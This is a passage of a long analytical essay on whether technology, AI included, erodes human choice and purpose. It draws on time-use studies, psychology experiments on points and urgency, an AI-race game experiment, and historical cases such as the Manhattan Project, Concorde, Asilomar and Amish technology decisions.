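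Users mostly did more work instead, with 85 percent saying they put the time they saved into other tasks at work. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks that existed only because of the chatbots, such as checking their output or writing rules for their use. Adopters didn't earn more on average, at least by the end of 2024.

This strongly supports the claim that faster tools save no time at work. Official records show the hours an employer pays for, though, so they miss the free time gained by somebody who finishes a report early and spends half an hour on a crossword or takes a longer lunch.

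The American study *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that working hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI. It used diaries from about 124,000 people between 2004 and 2023, and rated each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 relative to one at the 25th percentile. The extra work replaced leisure, mainly socializing, relaxing and travel.

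An effect of 3.75 hours a week is suspiciously large. The study measures how well AI suits an occupation, not whether anyone used it, and its diaries end in 2023, when many workers had barely tried a chatbot. Suppose the share of workers using AI was 25 percentage points higher in the high-exposure occupations than in the low-exposure ones. For AI use alone to explain the difference, each of those additional users would have had to work 15 extra hours a week. Jobs that suit AI are also often jobs that people can do from home, and work habits in those jobs were still changing after the pandemic.

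*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) used other American data and found that AI's positive effect on hours weakened markedly after language models arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden jump. It also found that workers in exposed jobs now switch between activities more often without changing employer, similar to what the Danish workers reported.

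Jiang and colleagues are more convincing about who has to work longer. In their data, the extra hours were greatest where workers had few other employers to choose from and where companies faced stiff competition for customers. A firm in a crowded market has to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices or faster service, so its employees get neither higher pay nor a shorter day. This is a small-scale example of the lost-control claim, because a firm that let its staff go home early would lose business.

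Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees from the inside, and described the results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Product managers and designers began writing code they would once have left to engineers, and engineers then spent time correcting it. People sent the AI one more request during lunch or just before leaving their desks. They often felt more productive but no less busy. The study covers a single company whose employees were enthusiastic about the tools, and it has no comparison group or measured change in total hours, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It does show that people can fill the time they save with more work without a manager telling them to.

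Most employees also have little choice about keeping the time they save, because they are paid by the week and not by the task. A freelance translator who finishes early can stop, as long as the price per page doesn't fall, but an office worker who finishes early usually gets something else to do. Shorter hours tend to come from collective agreements. In 1987, Danish unions and employers agreed to cut the standard week to 37 hours by 1990, though no new technology forced the change. Chatbots might still lead to such an agreement. The Danish records end in 2024 and the American diaries in 2023, before many offices had AI agents that could do long tasks alone, and a saving of a day a week would be much harder to fill with other work than one of 67 minutes.

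### What the hours leave out

Cowan counts vaccines and antibiotics among the technologies that changed housework most. In the 1920s, a child with measles might need a month of nursing. A mother today may spend the afternoon driving a healthy child to hockey practice instead of sitting at a sickbed. Both activities count as child care, so a time diary would show no change.

Ratings of enjoyment partly make up for what is missing from records of hours. In a 1985 survey that Ramey cites, Americans rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10, giving paid work 7, housework 5.8 and yard work 5. By that measure, a woman who replaced ten hours of housework with ten hours of paid work was better off, though she had no more leisure. But an activity can be worth doing even if people don't enjoy it much. Looking after a child's health scored 4.7, the same as going to the dentist, and few parents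 would conclude that they should have done less of it.

The records also don't show whether anyone could have refused the new demands. Vanek's housewives, the British drivers and the Danish office workers all filled the time their tools saved, but they may have had different reasons. To learn those reasons, a researcher would have to ask them, or offer them the time back and see whether they took it.

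Keynes's prediction about values is even harder to check, because time-use diaries don't record people's motives. An evening at home with a cat counts as leisure whether the owner is enjoying the cat or working out how much its kittens will sell for.

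## Experiments on hurry, urgency and scores

Experiments can show whether people keep pursuing a means after it no longer helps them. Psychologists have run several that come close to testing this, mostly with small prizes.

### Points and pistachio

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) offered students a gallon of ice cream for a short task. Six minutes of work earned vanilla and seven minutes earned pistachio, and about three quarters of the students chose six minutes. A second group had the same choice, but earned points that they then traded for the ice cream. Six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Vanilla required 50 to 99 points and pistachio required 100. More than half of this group chose seven minutes.

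The longer task raised a student's earnings from 10 points a minute to about 14, but it cut the ice cream earned per minute by a seventh. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream. Hsee and colleagues use "medium" for a token, such as points or money, that people earn through effort and can trade for something they want. They argue that a medium can make a worse option look better, as the points did here. They say it can also make an uncertain reward feel certain, as when someone reliably earns raffle tickets, or hide that extra effort brings less and less of the reward.

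This resembles what Simmel said about money, but there is a less dramatic explanation. A student may have wanted the best ice cream and wrongly assumed that the kind requiring 100 points was better than the kind requiring 60.

A 2013 experiment by Hsee and other colleagues avoids this problem. Students could listen to music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise, and they knew they could only eat the chocolates on the spot. Those who earned chocolates at a fast rate collected nearly eleven on average and ate about four. Some may have wanted a few spare in case they got hungry, but that is unlikely to explain seven extra. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing displacement in a laboratory, though the students endured only a few minutes of noise.

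Points don't affect everyone equally. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, had 69 people read an invented article arguing either that markets can change or that they are fixed. They then chose between a bank branch five minutes away that paid $100 at once and one six minutes away that paid $150 in three years. Adding points drew people toward the second branch if they had read that markets can change, but had much less effect on those who had read that markets are fixed. Each of the four groups had only about 17 people, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

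### The task that expires first

Deadlines can have a similar effect. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) describes five experiments. In one, with 124 people, participants chose between writing a product review for three chocolates and writing a similar one for five. Without deadlines, almost everyone chose five, according to ScienceAlert. The marketing newsletter *Why We Buy* puts the exceptions at 13 percent. In another group, the three-chocolate review had a ten-minute deadline and the other had a 24-hour deadline, and 31 percent chose three chocolates.

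People often have good reasons to do an urgent task first. The important one may be harder, or they may plan to do it afterward. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove these reasons by making the tasks alike and letting each person do only one. The pattern also appeared when the researchers paid participants in money, and people who felt busy in their daily lives were more prone to it.

Zhu told the reporter that such people seem to "lose sight of objectives and pursue tasks simply to get them done." This is the displacement claim, but it describes a minority. If the newsletter's figure is right, the deadline changed the choice of about 18 in 100 people, and more than two thirds still took the five chocolates. Zhu recommends stopping to think about outcomes before choosing. This can help only people who still want the better outcome but have stopped thinking about it.

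Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found the opposite error, that people sometimes give urgency too little weight. In two experiments, people played a game in which they ordered a list of tasks, each with a deadline and a point value, and earned money for their points. Those who chose tasks one at a time focused too much on the valuable ones and missed too many deadlines. Those who planned the whole order in advance came close to the best possible score, because they considered the full list before starting. Perhaps people overweight whichever number stands out, which was the deadline in the earlier experiment and the point value in Wu's.

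### The man in the doorway

Darley and Batson ran the best-known experiment on hurry, described in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). In December 1970 they asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in the building next door. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed and groaned.

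Among the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of those who thought they were late. These percentages imply groups of 8, 22 and 10 students, so only one student in the late group offered help. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few people its true size could be much smaller.

Half the students were on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, the parable in which a traveler stops to help a man robbers left half dead. Of these, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those who were going to talk about careers. Darley and Batson reported that the topic made no significant difference. With 40 students, the result is compatible with either no effect or a gain of 50 percentage points, so the many retellings that say the topic made no difference go beyond the data. The psychologist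 Anthony Greenwald reanalyzed the figures in 1975 and concluded that they favored the view that the parable increases helping.

The late students looked rather like Rosa's travelers on the way to the airport, but they were hurrying because an assistant was waiting for them, not because they put speed above people. Some seemed anxious after passing the man, and Darley and Batson suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" explains why these students didn't stop. Batson and other colleagues tested that idea in 1978. Students in a hurry mostly walked past a person in need if they believed the experimenter badly needed them, but mostly stopped if they believed their part hardly mattered. People who stop hurrying when it serves little purpose are still treating hurry as a means to an end.

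Other students fit the deliberation claim better. In interviews afterward, almost all of those who had been late said the man might have needed help, but some said they hadn't thought so as they passed him. They needed more time to recognize that they had a decision to make. Knowing about this effect may do little to protect people from it. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, found that people who had read about the seminary experiment gave its results little weight when predicting who would help in similar situations.

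### Eight seconds to decide

Hurry might affect how people answer a moral question as well as whether they notice it. In 2011 Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig gave people difficult dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Those who had eight seconds to answer were less willing to make the sacrifice than those who had three minutes.

In a larger study that Gustav Tinghög and colleagues reported in 2016, however, time pressure changed neither people's judgments nor how much they gave to charity. The experiments had more than 1,400 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States, who answered four dilemmas of this kind and made four decisions about how much money to give.

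A 2012 study of cooperation found that people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a common fund than people who had to wait before deciding. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 3,600 people, the hurried group gave 10 percentage points more, but only when the researchers excluded people who broke the time rules. About two thirds of the hurried group had missed the ten-second limit, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted everyone. People who decide quickly probably differ from people who don't, and excluding the slow ones made haste itself appear to cause generosity.

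Time pressure can make people more careful. In *Take it or leave it* (2019), Sugden, Wang and Zizzo studied how about 200 people responded to offers that expired within seconds. Extending an offer from 4 seconds to 12 made people 13 percent more likely to accept it, according to LSE Business Review's *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers* (2017). Sugden thinks firms benefit from such offers mainly because customers can't compare them with others.

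Critics who make the deliberation claim are usually concerned about losing time to gather information, such as the year a parliament might spend hearing witnesses and comparing other countries' laws. People given an extra minute in a laboratory can only reconsider the same facts, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether slower institutions would decide differently.

### Value capture

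Seven minutes of collecting points can't do much to a person's values, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in what happens over years. He calls it "value capture" when people with rich and still-developing values enter a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over their reasoning. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up walking on a sore ankle to reach 10,000 steps.

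Nguyen's explanation starts with institutions, which need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. Such measures have to leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. Before *U.S. News & World Report* ranked American law schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and which school would suit them. With the rankings, they can try to get into the highest-ranked school that will take them. Nguyen objects that this lets them skip the thinking through which they would have found out what they wanted.

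Value capture differs from a bad incentive. A dean may chase a higher rank because donors read the list, while privately thinking the ranking worthless. In value capture, the dean comes to believe that a high rank is what makes a school good. Both deans behave the same way while donors care about the ranking, but only the second continues to chase a higher rank after donors lose interest.

Hsee and colleagues found that points can change a choice, and Nguyen describes how such choices could become a way of life. But nobody followed the students in the ice-cream experiment to see whether they came to care about points, so Nguyen's account rests mainly on cases and on people recognizing themselves in it. Simple numbers can also do some good, since many people who vaguely want to be healthier only start walking when they begin to count their steps. Nguyen himself loves games, in which players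 care intensely about points for an evening and then stop, but this is much harder to do when a number decides someone's salary.

### What organizations add

Companies and governments can catch mistakes that a student alone with a table of points might miss. A company has accountants, and it may lose customers to a competitor if it wastes money. An organization can also make its members stop and think. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after surgical teams began pausing to go through a safety checklist. But managers can order a pause more easily than they can make people use it. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, most because the government required it, a 2014 study found no significant fall in deaths.

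Organizations also make these errors worse, mainly by tying people's pay to the number. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch staff for meeting targets for selling accounts, because customers with several accounts were more profitable. Under pressure to meet the targets, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have authorized. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practice in December 2013. By then, executives had good reason to know that the sales figures no longer tracked what they wanted, but the bank kept the targets until the autumn of 2016.

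American commanders in Vietnam also reported progress by counting enemy dead. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had served there, only 2 percent called the count a valid measure of progress.

Most of these people may not have confused a means with an end. Many bank employees knew that the accounts were useless and wanted to keep their jobs, and most of the generals didn't believe in the count. An organization can therefore pursue a pointless number even if its members know it is pointless, and it can avoid doing so even if they are as easily distracted as Hsee's students. Laboratory results about individuals can't show which will happen. That depends more on who sets the targets and what happens to someone who questions them.

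### Racing for two pounds

The experiments on points and deadlines also leave out competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy" and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

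Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The table gives a player's average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length, if each player sticks to one choice throughout. The amounts follow from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoff formulas.

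| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe | Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| Safe | Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |

Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose unsafe development, but neither prediction held. The difference between 64 and 56 percent may not be due to the risk either, because the 10 percent group was added later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

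A player who cared only about money would have good reason to be unsafe some of the time, so the 56 percent does not by itself show that people in a race forget what they are racing for. Two players who are always unsafe at the highest risk earn 14 pence each instead of £1.18, but a player who expects an unsafe rival still earns slightly more by being unsafe too. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about £1.99 on average.

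The players' responses to each other fit the lost-control claim better. In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after the rival had made one. But they looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and the effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant in the type of analysis they had planned. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker still. It was barely significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another, and it applied mainly to players who had just made a safe choice.

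Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. The players also couldn't talk or make agreements, as people can in role-play exercises with policymakers. Testing the displacement claim would require a further change to the game, such as announcing partway through that the prize was now worth nothing and that unsafe choices no longer paid extra, and then seeing who kept racing.

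## Historical cases of racing, stopping and choosing

Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, heard something close to that announcement in late 1944. Many were building an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would have one first, but they learned that Germany was hardly trying. Their response and the histories of supersonic airliners, genetic engineering and the Amish help to test the lost-control claim, that nobody can choose where technology goes.

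### The bomb without a race

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. As Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. They did, but that same year Germany decided a bomb would take too much effort. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program wasn't making real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American program, the Manhattan Project, wouldn't accept this as final. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a team inspecting captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had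 no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat says that the news from Germany ended "the whole purpose" of his being at Los Alamos. He was a Polish physicist on the British team and had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he had heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies, but he told The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news from Germany. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* calls him the only scientist who left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, so they couldn't easily follow his example.

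Rotblat published this account forty years later. His biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" but "no less noble" in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his account. He also had a wife missing in Poland and was wanted back at a laboratory in Liverpool. Still, he left when nearly everyone else stayed.

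When Rotblat asked colleagues why they kept working on the bomb, most said they were curious whether it would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. Those who wanted to end the war with Japan had a new purpose for the bomb, so they hadn't mistaken a means for an end. Richard Feynman's explanation better fits the claim that means displace ends. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) reports that Feynman, asked about it shortly before his death, said ruefully that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

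In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, recalls putting up notices in early 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget." J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that he would get into trouble with security, then came and dominated the discussion. About twenty people debated why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. They agreed to finish it and demonstrate it before the founding of the United Nations, so that nobody would plan the peace without knowing about the bomb. But the first test took place on July 16, after delegates had signed the UN Charter on June 26. Work on the bomb continued after that deadline passed, though one could argue that the UN had yet to begin its own work.

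Scientists on the same project in Chicago had finished most of their work by then and had more time to think. In June 1945 a group of them led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. This somewhat supports the deliberation claim. But the group included Leo Szilard, who would probably have raised the question anywhere, and the group did not persuade the government.

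The officials in charge had never shared Rotblat's purpose. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a May 1943 committee meeting that discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. The members reasoned that if it failed to explode, Japan would learn less from it than Germany would. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani half a century later that he was amazed to hear this. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) gives the bomb's purpose as winning the present war sooner and saving American lives, a goal that Germany's failure to build its own bomb did little to affect.

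Money already spent and reputations at stake also pushed officials to continue. The project cost about $2 billion, and in March 1945 the official James Byrnes warned President Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. Groves told the undersecretary of war that month that flinching from using the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. According to a note that Byers quotes, the two agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. In his memoirs, excerpted in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption that an invasion of the* (2025), Groves says that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it spent more, and that President Truman's decision was one of "noninterference."

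Even so, Stimson struck Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list and kept it off, although Groves asked him several times to put it back. Officials could change course when they wanted to, but most of those with the authority wanted the bomb, and the scientists who wanted a different course had no authority to set one. That is a serious complaint about who decided, but it doesn't show that nobody could have decided differently.

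### Should taxpayers buy a faster airliner?

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. President Kennedy announced an American rival in June 1963, a day after Pan American reserved several Concordes. Each generation of airliners had been faster than the last, and many people assumed a supersonic one was "the next step in progress," as Bell (1974) puts it in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*.

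Airlines ordered 122 of the American planes, according to HistoryLink. But Boeing's design grew from 450,000 pounds to 675,000, which meant fewer passengers or a shorter range. The added weight also meant a louder sonic boom, the thunderclap people hear all along a supersonic plane's route. In 1964 the government had flown fighters over Oklahoma City to test how residents would react to sonic booms. After six months of up to eight booms a day, about a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them.

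Taxpayers were covering 90 percent of the development cost of the supersonic transport, though HistoryNet notes that nobody had yet shown the plane was needed. A *New York Times* article quoted by Gizmodo asked whether its commercial prospects were good, "and if so, why did it have to rely on Government funding?" President Nixon's supporters were left to argue for it on the grounds of national pride and jobs. The Senate voted against more money by 51 to 46 in March 1971. When the administration tried to revive the plane in May, the Senate rejected it by 58 to 37, as Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported. By then the government had spent about $860 million and owed more on its contracts. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial from March 1971, remarked that economists and ecologists were for once on the same side. This helps explain the result, since senators who objected to the noise or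 the cost could vote together against funding the plane without agreeing on what air travel is for.

Britain's new Labour government tried to drop Concorde in 1964 but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause. Earlier British ministers had left one out because they feared the French would quit. Concorde's development cost rose from an estimate of about £160 million to more than £1 billion. Only fourteen planes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines, which flew them from 1976 until 2003. They crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and British Airways eventually made money flying them, but only because taxpayers had paid to develop them.

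The American decision looks good in hindsight. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST turned out* argues that it saved the country from a commercial disaster, and the steep rise in fuel prices after 1973 would have made things worse. Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* disagrees, blaming politics and entrenched business interests more than economics for the lack of a successor to Concorde. Politics did play a part, since the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the best routes. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift that ban, and several companies hope to try again with quieter planes.

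The American vote is close to decisive evidence against the strong form of the lost-control claim. The United States left a race against two rivals, one of them its Cold War enemy, after spending most of a billion dollars. The Soviet Union flew its plane first but carried passengers for less than a year. Britain's experience fits the claim better because its ministers wanted to stop and couldn't without paying heavily. But an agreement, not competition, kept them in the project. This matters for critics who hope treaties will let governments slow a technology down, because a treaty can also keep one going.

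### Biologists call a halt

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Because the virus caused tumors in hamsters, colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. Others soon found an easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

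In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, issued similar rules in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years, when the feared outbreaks didn't happen.

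The moratorium is impressive because many laboratories could do these experiments cheaply, nobody had been hurt, and any laboratory that ignored it might have published first. But its purpose was to prevent accidents, and the organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked in 1976 whether anyone had the right to interfere irreversibly with millions of years of evolution to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity. Berg later answered that the uses his critics had in mind were still far off, while the safety question was urgent.

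Berg was probably right that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. In a few days, biologists can settle which experiments need a sealed room, but not whether parents should choose their children's genes. The questions that Asilomar left out remained, though. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar around the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organization that would use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Many countries already had laws against what he did, so societies had answered part of what Asilomar left out. They had more than forty years to do so because genetic engineering was hard to apply to people.

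Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided more publicly. In 1976 the city council halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT, and a board of residents, few of them scientists, heard evidence for several months. The board let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. More time changed the decision only slightly, which counts against the deliberation claim. But the council had asked the board about public health, so even here nobody formally considered whether the research was worth doing.

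### How the Amish decide

The Amish start with the question that Asilomar left out, and judge a tool by its effect on family and mutual aid. Each church district of a few dozen families makes its own decisions and reviews its rules before communion twice a year. Members often watch what happens when somebody tries a tool before they decide whether to allow it, which partly answers the objection that people can't know what a technology is for until they have used it.

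In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some Amish families had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Church leaders thought the phone encouraged gossip and replaced visits, and they banned it from homes around 1910. About a fifth of the members left the church, partly over the ban. Decades later, the church allowed shared phones in sheds after members argued that they needed to call doctors and vets.

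Choosing which technology to adopt is harder under commercial pressure. In the late 1960s, dairies told farmers that they would only buy milk from refrigerated tanks, which normally ran on power from the public grid. The Lancaster Amish didn't want to connect to the grid, but many of them made their living selling milk. The dairies agreed not to collect on Sundays, and the Amish bishops accepted tanks that ran on diesel engines and batteries, which let the farmers keep selling milk without connecting to the grid.

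The number of Amish in North America has doubled about every twenty years and now exceeds 400,000, so deciding this way hasn't ruined them. But family and friends may shun a baptized member who defies the rules, and some of the apparent agreement must come from fear of that. The Amish also depend on other people's hospitals and on an army they won't serve in, whereas a country that gave up a weapon would have no neighbor to protect it. Their method works best for technologies everyone can see. A bishop can tell who has a car, but a smartphone is easy to hide, and some young Amish people carry one.

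### How often do people say no?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a much wider range of technologies that people have slowed or avoided over safety or ethics despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and a good deal of medical research. Katja Grace points out that countries with different cultures have mostly left human genetic engineering alone without any explicit agreement. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought." She also mentions penicillin, which nobody seriously tried to turn into a drug until 1939, although Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

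AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has tried to make this more systematic. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because pursuing it would have harmed others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
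|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 |

These estimates are very rough, with each range spanning a factor of ten. The geoengineering figure also assumes that geoengineering would work without serious side effects, though nobody knows whether it would. Even so, the list is strong evidence against the idea that people always build whatever pays. It is much weaker evidence of how often they refuse, because the project collects refusals and doesn't count the technologies that went ahead despite similar objections. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates,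 but many still need analysis, and some may turn out to be technologies that didn't work very well.

The delay to the vaccine trials is also a strange example of a society choosing its direction, because hardly anyone wanted it. AI Impacts attributes the delay to the incentives of ethics boards, whose members get the blame if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved but not if thousands die waiting for a vaccine. Caution can keep people from a technology they want in much the same way that competition can push them into one they would rather not have.

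### Rivals, money, harm and authority

| Case | Rivals | Harm visible at the time | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb after November 1944 | None close | None before the first test | A few officials, in secret | They finished and used it |
| American supersonic airliner | Britain and France, Soviet Union | Noise in tests | Congress, by public vote | Congress stopped it |
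| Concorde | United States until 1971, Soviet Union | Noise in tests | Two governments, bound by treaty | They built it at a loss |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in many countries | None | Researchers, later their funders | They paused, then resumed with rules |
| Amish telephones | None | Gossip and fewer visits | Church districts | They moved them out of the house |

Whether people stopped a project probably depended more on what they thought they would gain by winning than on how many rivals they had. The bomb builders carried on without a rival, while Congress gave up a supersonic plane that had two, which is hard to explain if competition is what takes away people's choice. American officials thought that the bomb would end a war and give them an advantage over the Soviet Union, but few senators could say what the country would lose if only the French and British flew supersonic.

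Past spending didn't decide the outcome either, since both American projects had already cost a great deal. The difference was that the airliner's supporters had to ask Congress for more money in public. In 1944 Senator Harry Truman wanted to investigate the costly secret project, and the War Department refused. Regular public votes force supporters to explain again what a project is for. They also let people stop it without anyone having to admit a mistake, an admission Groves plainly dreaded.

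Visible harm helped opponents of the airliner, but the biologists stopped before anyone was hurt. They could stop because a small group who knew each other did most of the work, and a pause of a few months hardly set them back. In every case where people changed course, those who objected either had the authority to stop or could persuade somebody who did.

Four histories that differ in so many ways aren't enough to separate these influences. People still tell these stories because they are dramatic, so they may not be typical. Rotblat and Wilson also gave their accounts decades after the war. The cases are enough to reject the strong form of the lost-control claim, but testing the weaker form would require a count of ordinary technologies, which Grace's list doesn't yet provide.

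AI has something in common with each of these cases. Like the bomb scientists, some people joined AI companies because they feared that someone worse would build it first. A researcher who resigns today may change as little as Rotblat did. Compton inferred what Germany was doing from what its scientists were able to do, and American officials could easily make the same mistake about China. But AI companies know that their rivals are real, because they can use each other's products.

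Like the airliner, AI is very expensive and disturbs local residents, in this case those near data centers. But private investors pay for most of it, so legislators don't vote every year on whether to continue. They could create occasions to decide, for example by requiring a license for each new generation of models. They would also need a better estimate of the benefits of winning the race, because an AI system that gave its owner a military advantage would be much harder to give up than a fast plane.

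Like Berg and his colleagues, the AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for the ability to slow down were warning about their own work. But Berg could postpone an experiment without answering to shareholders. Genentech, which made genetic engineering into an industry, was founded in 1976, a year after Asilomar. A moratorium would have been harder to arrange once investors were waiting for products.

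The Amish example applies to people who use AI rather than those who build it. A school can decide that students will write their first drafts without a chatbot, and can review the rule after a year, whatever OpenAI or China does. An accounting firm has less freedom, because its clients may leave for a cheaper competitor that uses AI. It might still bargain over the terms, as the Lancaster farmers did with the dairies.

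## Formal models of speed, direction and racing

Researchers can use a formal model to compare how well off people would be if technology advanced faster or slower. They can't test this directly, because nobody can rerun the twentieth century a few years faster. The modeller specifies what counts as valuable and how speed affects it. The result follows from these assumptions by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

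### Getting there a year sooner

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what would happen if all progress, including scientific, economic and moral progress, ran permanently one year ahead of schedule. Economists usually treat this as a clear gain because, if life keeps improving, people in every future year would live as well as they would otherwise have lived a year later. Ord objects that humanity will end at some point, and progress may bring that end forward too.

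Suppose humanity has 100 years left, and the value of each year rises steadily from 1 now to 10 at the end, so that v(t) = 1 + 0.09t. The average is 5.5 and the total is 550. Now suppose progress jumps ahead by one year. If the end date is fixed, people skip a year worth about 1 and gain a year worth about 10, so the total rises by 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, they only lose the skipped year, and the total falls by about 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

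Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives general formulas for such changes. With a fixed end date, the gain from moving everything earlier is:

gain ≈ (value per year at the end − value per year now) × years moved forward

The table applies his definitions to the 100-year example. Making every year 1 percent better is the simplest kind of change of direction, since people reach each stage when they would have anyway, but each stage is better.

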